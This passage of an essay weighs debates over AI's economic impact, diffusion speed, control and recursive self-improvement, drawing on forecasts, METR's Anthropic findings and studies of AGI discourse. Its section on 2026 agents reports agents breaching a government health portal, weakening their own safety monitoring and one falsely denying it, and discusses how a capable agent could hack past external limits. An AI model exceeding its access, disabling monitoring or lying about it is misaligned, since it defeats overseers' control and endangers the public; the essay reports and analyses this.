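Multiplying the four gives about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. The abstract of the first version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the upper limit at 0.71%. Acemoglu later lowered it to 0.66%, the figure Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite. He suspected even this was too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expected smaller savings on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success.

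The inputs now look dated because they describe chatbots that could not work alone for more than a moment. If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks, the estimate would rise to about 3%. If the saving per task also doubled, it would rise to about 6%, or 0.6 percentage points a year. That would be a very good decade for a rich country, but still far below what forecasters of rapid transformation expect.

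Other economists have used the same framework and arrived at larger estimates. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) included a wider range of occupations and estimated a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, writing a few months after Acemoglu, got a median estimate of roughly 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure. The formula is simple, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from the inputs economists choose.

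The formula also leaves out new inventions. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the largest of them, such as faster research, in a sentence. If AI let more fields make discoveries by spending money on computing power, productivity growth might double. The objection is strong because the formula counts only the savings on today's tasks. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so an economist who uses it has more or less assumed that AI won't transform the economy.

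American output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate of 3.6% for that quarter, but quarterly figures fluctuate. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Part of that improvement came before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain all of it.

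These statistics are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's estimate. Earlier in 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change almost three times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted. The statistics are better at ruling out large effects, and they show no sign that AI is already adding several percentage points a year to American productivity.

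### How fast AI is spreading in 2026

Software engineering most challenges the claim that diffusion is slow, since programmers like new tools and face few regulations on using them. Narayanan told Persuasion that AI now writes most code. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said in April 2026 that AI generated 65% of its new code. Coding agents went from a novelty to a standard tool in little more than a year. The first three stages did not take decades in this profession, so the forecast now depends almost entirely on the fourth.

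The figure of 30% more releases can also support either view. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with an eightfold increase in code, which makes it look small, but it is very large next to productivity growth of about 2% a year. If lawyers, accountants and civil servants each got a gain of that size within a couple of years of adopting agents, few people would call the change slow. They might not get one, though, because programmers can run their code to see whether it works, and there is no such test for a legal argument. Programmers also still spend a lot of time supervising agents. In one set of recorded sessions, only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into the version the developers saved.

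Driverless cars are at the other extreme, since they are physical, regulated and dangerous when they fail. Waymo, the leading American operator, gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). By the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is a large sample, but Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so it equals less than a hundredth of 1% of a single year's driving.

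On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, though city rides continued. Cars that were on average much safer than human drivers still lost access to some roads because of their behavior in a rare situation. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this for high-stakes uses of AI. But slow adoption probably leads to more deaths in this case, and Kapoor and colleagues list resistance to driverless cars among the ways that protecting the status quo can do harm.

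Most jobs lie somewhere between programming and driving, and it's reasonable to expect AI to spread through them at different speeds. But slow diffusion protects society only from effects that depend on diffusion. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the authors' account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers called for extraordinary government action. Their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), agreed that a criminal who attacks a hospital's computers doesn't have to redesign an organisation first. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers, which can't be inferred from the 40 years it took to electrify factories.

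### Capability and power

The claim about control begins with a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, and power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor think writers on superintelligence blur the two by calling both "intelligence".

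Once capability and power are separated, the feared loss of control has two steps: very capable AI gains a lot of power, and then it uses that power against people's wishes. Many who hold this fear doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that capabilities will increase indefinitely, and want to prevent the first step. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the point, saying that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so that a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

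Engineers already have many such limits. They can give a program access only to the files and tools its task requires, which security specialists call least privilege. They can add circuit breakers that stop it when something crosses a threshold, make its actions reversible, and use simpler, more reliable programs to monitor it. The authors don't want a person to have to approve every action, because reviewers get bored and approve everything, and competitors who skip the step will be faster.

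The authors think firms have a commercial reason to control AI well, and that regulation can strengthen it. In their example of driverless cars, Waymo was cautious and did best, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and then closed. They admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, it's clear whose car it was, but researchers still argue about what harm social media feeds do, so social media companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety. The authors also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a big gap, because armies have strong reasons to give machines power quickly and don't answer to customers.

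Critics question whether the external limits will hold. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a tool people can control without technical breakthroughs, although its author thinks some of the policies that view's proponents recommend may still be right.

### What the agents of 2026 did

Events in 2026 tested the authors' optimism about firms. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

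That June, Narayanan and Kapoor had described reports of poorly supervised coding agents as "man bites dog" stories, which spread because such carelessness is unusual. Nineteen cases from OpenAI alone make their explanation harder to believe, but don't refute it, because the company runs a vast number of agents and nobody outside it knows what fraction go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor said that the lack of data on poorly supervised AI was one of the most critical gaps in what we know.

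Their remark that people needn't worry about what is in the news has a different problem, which is that it assumes failures reach the news. The Australian case took three months to get there. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites that case and an incident in May as examples of the risk that companies will report too little. It also finds that the European duty to report has important limits. Norms and liability can't do much about an incident that only the developer knows about.

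The authors could fairly reply that these cases support their advice. If an agent gets into a government portal, either it had access it didn't need or the portal was badly defended, and engineers can fix both problems without knowing the agent's goals. None of the cases led to anything like a loss of control over AI in general. Mensch and many security specialists also favour the authors' remedy of placing limits outside the model.

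Two of OpenAI's cases fit the authors' argument less well. In October the company said that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Monitoring is the kind of external limit the authors recommend, and it failed because the agents had access to it. Engineers can remove that access, but this gets harder as agents get better at finding flaws in software, because every external limit on a computer program is either software or depends on people who use software. An agent skilled enough at breaking into computers can use that capability to gain power without anyone's permission.

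The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the two are not independent. The authors are right that for most abilities, power comes from outside the AI system. Hacking is an exception, and persuasion would be another if AI became very good at it, which the authors doubt.

The outcome also depends on what people choose. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy. He thinks that those who treat this future as inevitable and hope alignment will save us have given up too early. Many people would agree that it is undesirable. But a company that lets AI make more of its decisions may be faster and cheaper to run than one that doesn't, and it can hand them over in small steps that each seem reasonable. Narayanan says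 that preventing this will take policy, politics and hard work, so he is describing an outcome people could achieve more than one he expects by default. He also says that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and he names AI that improves itself as a possible one.

### Whether "normal" concedes too much

Critics of the industry have attacked the thesis from the opposite side. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave in November, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, and asks what changed. She doesn't think AI now works as advertised, and suspects that people have got used to the false claims.

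Watters objects mainly to the word "normal". She argues that calling AI the latest in a line of ordinary technologies assumes that technology develops in only one direction and that this direction is progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied automation in American industry after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers shaped their work to suit company owners and government agencies, whose support they needed, and so were never neutral servants of progress. On this view, those who predict doom and those who see AI as normal technology both make the mistake of telling people that AI is coming and they must adapt, when they could refuse it.

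This reading of the 2025 essay is only partly fair. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that technology determines its own future, and they worry at length about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power. They have also written that the title was a compromise, because "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world but would not have made clear what they were arguing against.

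Watters has a stronger case against what Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November 2026. They sorted responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take bottlenecks seriously, and placed themselves among those who do both. They criticised people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and said that preserving the status quo for its own sake "stands in the way of technology-enabled societal progress". But a teacher may want to keep AI out of a classroom because they have looked at what it does to pupils, not because they want to preserve the status quo for its own sake. The scheme has no obvious place for someone who understands both the technology and the bottlenecks and wants to keep some of the bottlenecks.

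## The case that AI could speed up its own development

Narayanan says that his framework could fail if AI began to improve itself, and the forecasters who expect rapid transformation think this will happen soon. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

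Today's version of the argument is that AI will automate AI research and so improve faster, and that the resulting systems will get around the bottlenecks that slowed earlier technologies, making those technologies a poor guide to AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this case and puts the start of the feedback loop two to ten years away. The forecasters accept that AI will take over research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. But they point out that exponential growth is gradual too, and that gradual change can still be dangerously steep.

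### Why slow adoption might not matter

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim that AI spreads slowly with examples of cautious institutions, such as hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers to decide. This reply is a good argument that people can start using AI quickly, but a weaker one that institutions can adapt quickly, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still works in the same hospital with the same number of beds.

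The argument depends on how quickly AI companies themselves adopt AI, not on how quickly hospitals do. AI companies face little regulation, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. If they improve AI enough this way, slower industries will eventually get systems far more capable than those they now hesitate to adopt. The forecasters expect such systems to help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

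They also dispute that the world limits how fast AI can learn. Driverless cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the forecasters think the real obstacle is that AI needs too much data, and that research could fix this. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent practicing how to see, move and guess what other people will do. But it does show that learning to drive need not take twenty years. The argument is weaker for drug trials, because even a system that could learn everything from one trial would have to wait for the trial to finish.

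### The milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach three milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

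The last definition is close to strong AGI. These definitions are more precise than most definitions of AGI because they specify a choice. But no company will ever face that exact choice, so somebody still has to guess what a company would choose.

The main difference between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher is what the forecasters call research taste, roughly the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Without it, a company with unlimited programmers could still waste its computing power on bad ideas.

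*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the project's original model used time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons. The forecasters use them to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. They then model how automation changes the pace of research.

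### When self-improvement sustains itself

Sceptics often object that AI can't produce more chips just by thinking harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software might be enough without more chips. Suppose the supply of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research. Let *A* be AI's efficiency, the amount of research work it can do with a given amount of computing power. Doubling *A* then has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers.

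Two things work against the loop. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. Ideas also get harder to find, because people find the easy ones first. Economists combine these effects in one equation for the speed at which *A* rises:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

Here *k* is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, *r* is greater than 1 and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer. So self-improvement keeps its pace only if each gain in ability speeds up research at least as much as it makes the next gain harder.

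Suppose the first doubling takes a year. In a loop that fades, each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling twice as hard, so each takes 2/1.5, or about 1.33, times as long as the last, and the second takes 16 months. If each doubling instead makes research twice as fast and the next doubling only 1.5 times as hard, each takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the second takes nine months.

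| Doubling | Months needed if the loop fades | Months needed if it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 16 | 9 |
| 3rd | 21 | 7 |
| 4th | 28 | 5 |
| 5th | 38 | 4 |
| Time for ten doublings | 50 years | Under 4 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. Modest differences in λ and β determine whether that takes fifty years or less than four, and nobody has measured either well. In practice, people still do part of the research, which limits the loop. Companies also keep buying chips, so AI could keep improving quickly even if the loop were weakening.

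### The time it takes to go round the loop

If the accelerating case continued forever, all its doublings together would take 48 months, after which AI would be infinitely efficient. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces this impossible result to the assumption that each improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

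Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and shrinks fast enough. If every round of improvement takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

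Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He expects that a period of faster-than-exponential growth would most likely end when they can't shorten the generation time further.

Ord's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because it rules out only the most extreme mathematical possibility, that ability becomes infinite. Ability could still grow very quickly, which is what people worry about. For example, suppose a loop has a fixed generation time of three months, and each generation adds the square of the current level of ability. Starting from 2, ability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, a 900-fold increase in nine months.

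### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, thinks the feedback loop of AI improving AI is far too weak to cause runaway growth. In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress, and superhuman AI in areas such as formal mathematics, where a machine can check its own answers. But he thinks runaway growth would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

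Naam's evidence includes OpenAI's figures on how often its models complete the company's own research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that in the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models that year, to reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours. The real work was therefore about 16 times harder than the benchmarks suggested, though he grants that the two sets of tasks differ. He also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none entirely by itself.

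These figures are good evidence that AI could not run a laboratory in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up its own development. A model that needs correcting every quarter of an hour can still make its user much faster, so AI can speed up AI research while people are still involved. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

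### The speed-up at Anthropic

The main evidence on the other side comes from four METR researchers who examined Anthropic's work, with its permission, for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw data on training and computing power, interviewed staff, and looked at unreleased models' scores. They published their conclusions on 5 November.

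METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks to compare how fast the company's models improved before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast after that date as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

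The AI Futures Project converts this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI alone by adding roughly 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original 1. The same calculation gives a range of 1.24 to 2.6 when applied to the ends of METR's wider range. At 1.24, AI would be a useful tool, while at 2.6 it would already contribute more to the pace of progress than everything else combined.

There are several reasons to be careful with the central estimate:

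- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than progress in general. METR says so itself.
- Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later one look fast.
- Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump in the spring and no other change of pace.
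- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that it was commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new training method that mainly helps with tasks whose answers can be checked could produce this pattern without any self-improvement.

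The measured rate of progress also depends on the units. Ord observes that chess programs have improved at a steady rate in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and both descriptions are correct. "Twice as fast" at Anthropic means twice as many index points a year, which doesn't imply that the models' ability to do research is growing twice as fast.

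Even so, METR's estimate is the best available, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the claim in its title on tests of public models, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Tools this good probably have some effect on the work of the people who build them.

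### What a speed-up says about the loop

A speed-up of 1.7 isn't enough to show that the loop sustains itself, because the feedback condition depends on how the speed-up changes as AI gets better. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the speed-up then stayed at that level, progress would continue at the new pace without accelerating further.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Yet the company as a whole progressed less than twice as fast. If both figures are right, each doubling of research labour made progress only about 1.16 times as fast, presumably because staff were waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. The loop would then accelerate only if each doubling of efficiency made the next doubling less than 1.16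 times as hard, which is a demanding condition.

The figure of 12 is probably far too high. METR treated it as very weak evidence, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly concedes that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day but were almost certainly not eight times as productive. If the true gain were threefold, each doubling of labour would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, and the loop would be much more likely to produce an intelligence explosion. The case for an explosion therefore gets stronger if staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, because the same speed-up would have taken less extra labour.

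METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the visit and it has little confidence in the conclusion. It also found that AI still worked mostly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This agrees with the company figures that Naam cites. AI has sped up research a good deal but cannot yet do the hardest part, so the speed-up could stall there, or grow sharply once AI can do that part.

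### The forecasts and how they have moved

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that every author now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The METR report was their largest single source of evidence. They reached their dates in several ways:

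| Method | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the cases that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

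The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the five dates rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work. An error in those sources would move several dates at once. The full model's prediction also depends on the recent speed-ups it is required to match, and it moved later when the forecasters added a speed-up of only 1.2 for May.

Another oddity is that the model's earlier forecast had failed. In August, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. That speed-up then seemed to happen, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. The forecasters mostly concluded that it was the model, but they looked for the reason and reported no firm answer. They may be right, but a model that has just missed badly for unknown reasons is a shaky basis for predicting a date three months away.

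The AI Futures Project's forecasts have shifted a lot before. In its original scenario of April 2025, coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By the end of that year, the project had pushed superintelligence back to 2034, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Between August and November, Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

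Forecasters ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and these forecasters have moved in both directions, though critics sometimes treat such revisions as a sign of bad faith. The revisions do show that nobody should rely heavily on a particular year, since one report on one company moved a median by about three years.

Other people who expect rapid progress disagreed about how much the METR report should matter. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz recounts that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, warned that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz, who was more cautious, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting to a report that should have surprised them less. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is herself alarmed, said that the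 debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### Where the limits lie

Both camps agree that AI is limited today, but they disagree about whether the important limits lie inside AI systems, where research can remove them, or outside, where it can't.

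Poor research taste, frequent mistakes and a need for huge amounts of data are limits of the AI systems themselves. If these limits are what holds AI back, then the companies are working on the right problem, and success would make further success easier. Narayanan and Kapoor think that laws, patients, factories and people's willingness to hand over decisions will determine how quickly AI changes the world, however good the systems become.

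Computing power falls between the two. AI can't produce chips on demand, but it can find ways to learn more from each experiment, and nobody knows how far that can go. λ and β largely measure this, so researchers could in principle use better data to settle whether an intelligence explosion could happen inside a laboratory.

Better data from laboratories would not settle what happens next. Suppose regulators will approve a cancer drug only if patients live longer. However intelligent an AI is, it would have to wait five years to learn how many patients survive that long. It might find a blood test that can predict, after three months, whether patients will survive long-term, but a regulator would still have to accept the test. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to be very good at persuading regulators in cases like this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become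 so persuasive, and they think people can refuse.

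## Whether talk of AGI takes attention from other problems

People who say that AGI distracts from other problems are claiming that those problems would get more attention, more money or better laws if people talked less about AGI. They can't establish this just by showing that newspapers write a lot about AGI while employers go on using biased hiring software. Growing concern about biased software wouldn't refute the claim either, because that concern might have grown faster without AGI to compete with.

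The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 makes the comparison harder because it raised interest in nearly everything to do with AI. Talk of AGI and concern about present harms would probably have risen together even if each was taking some attention from the other.

The claim could also be true of institutions but false of individuals. A reader can easily worry about two things, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislature sits for a limited number of days a year.

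Most of the research is about existential risk, usually meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Talk of AGI is broader, because it includes promises of abundance as well as warnings.

### What readers worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

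Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human survival, each with a short opening passage. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

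The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. Mostly they didn't:

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Effect when first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
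| Can AI cause them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed the usual threshold. It didn't recur in the third experiment, where the results are compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but not 0.4. That experiment had no British participants, though, so the headlines may still have affected British readers differently.

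This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But rating scales don't make people choose between dangers, so a participant could give every danger a nine. Someone who rates two dangers highly might still donate to a charity that addresses only one of them, or write to a politician about only one.

The experiments also can't show what editors and ministers do. Participants who weren't shown the existential headlines could read nothing instead, but an editor who drops a story about AGI has to print something else. If stories about AGI replace stories about bias, the public may hear less about bias, even though reading about AGI doesn't make anyone care less about it.

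### Summits, research and the press

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, think talk of AGI took governments' attention from other problems in 2023. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers had documented and the risks officials discussed at the Bletchley Park summit and in the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on AI. In their account, the press amplified statements about extinction, and the idea then spread into policy. To show what officials were missing, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks into 14 categories, covering harm to individuals, society and the natural world.

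The review found plenty of research on present harms, much of it on bias and discrimination, which makes it harder to believe that talk of AGI holds back such research. The complaint must then be that governments ignored this work. The evidence for that is thinner, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed academic papers, not the discussions at the summits. They also can't show what would have happened without talk of AGI. If Britain held a summit because of fear of catastrophe, then without that fear it might have held no summit, rather than one about bias.

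*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers an explanation of how the distraction could last. Ordinary hype tends to fade when people try the product and are disappointed. "Deep hype" consists of promises too vague and too far in the future to check now, so they never disappoint anyone and can keep attracting money and attention for years. Warnings help sustain it as much as promises do, because both present AGI as enormously important and its developers as the people who must guide it. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that this displaces concern about biased algorithms, the environment and lost jobs.

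The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists mainly of statements by people who promote AGI. These can show that executives like to talk about the distant future, but not that anyone else neglected the present as a result. Jobs are also a strange example of a neglected subject, since AGI is meant to outperform people at paid work, which gives them an obvious reason to worry. Belsunces Gonçalves even says that a paper on jobs that OpenAI helped write in 2023 added to the "hysteria" about AI.

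Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as two premises and reject most of it. According to the first premise, talk of existential risk has four effects. According to the second, anything with those effects distracts from the harm that AI does today. They reply to each supposed effect:

- It increases hype and investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because its success attracted investors and alarmed people at the same time.
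- It lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves. They answer that executives are prominent in many industries because they already have money and power, and that many academics and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction too.
- It lets companies steer discussion towards the future. They find little evidence of this and point out that companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures.
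- It leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

The first two replies are good. The third is weak, since a company can apologise for a faulty product and talk about superintelligence in the same week. The fourth was right about California in 2024, but a year later the state passed SB 53, its law on the most powerful models.

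Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. As talk of extinction increased, internet searches about AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew. This shows that interest in ethics did not collapse, but not how much interest there would have been without such talk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning a model's training data, while a developer worried about superintelligence might think this achieves little.

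Counting hearings, bills and research grants by topic over several years would give better evidence. If talk of AGI crowds out other subjects, their share should fall after an event that suddenly increases that talk, such as the 2023 statement. A falling share wouldn't be enough by itself, because hearings on extinction could be added without replacing any others. The number of hearings, bills and grants on other subjects should also grow more slowly than in countries where the statement got less coverage.

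### Laws

Some of the critics' best evidence comes from state laws. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, which would have made organisations assess the risk of discrimination when they used AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The state later repealed and replaced it, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale. California's SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, has served as a model for New York and Illinois. It makes developers of the most powerful models publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. We would expect this pattern if talk of AGI took attention from problems such as discrimination.

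But legislators may simply have found it easier to regulate a few companies than tens of thousands, regardless of what they had read about AGI. SB 53 applies to a handful of AI companies, whereas Colorado's law would have affected a great many employers, landlords and lenders, all with a reason to complain about the cost.

Federal rules on AI's present harms were also weakened for reasons that had little to do with AGI. A former member of President Biden's technology staff, writing in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, recalls helping to develop an executive order on AI and the principles called the AI Bill of Rights. Swoboda and colleagues cite the order as an example of policy that dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The former official says the second Trump administration quickly dismantled this work to please Silicon Valley, but also blames the Biden team for making policy without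 building public support when most Americans knew little about AI.

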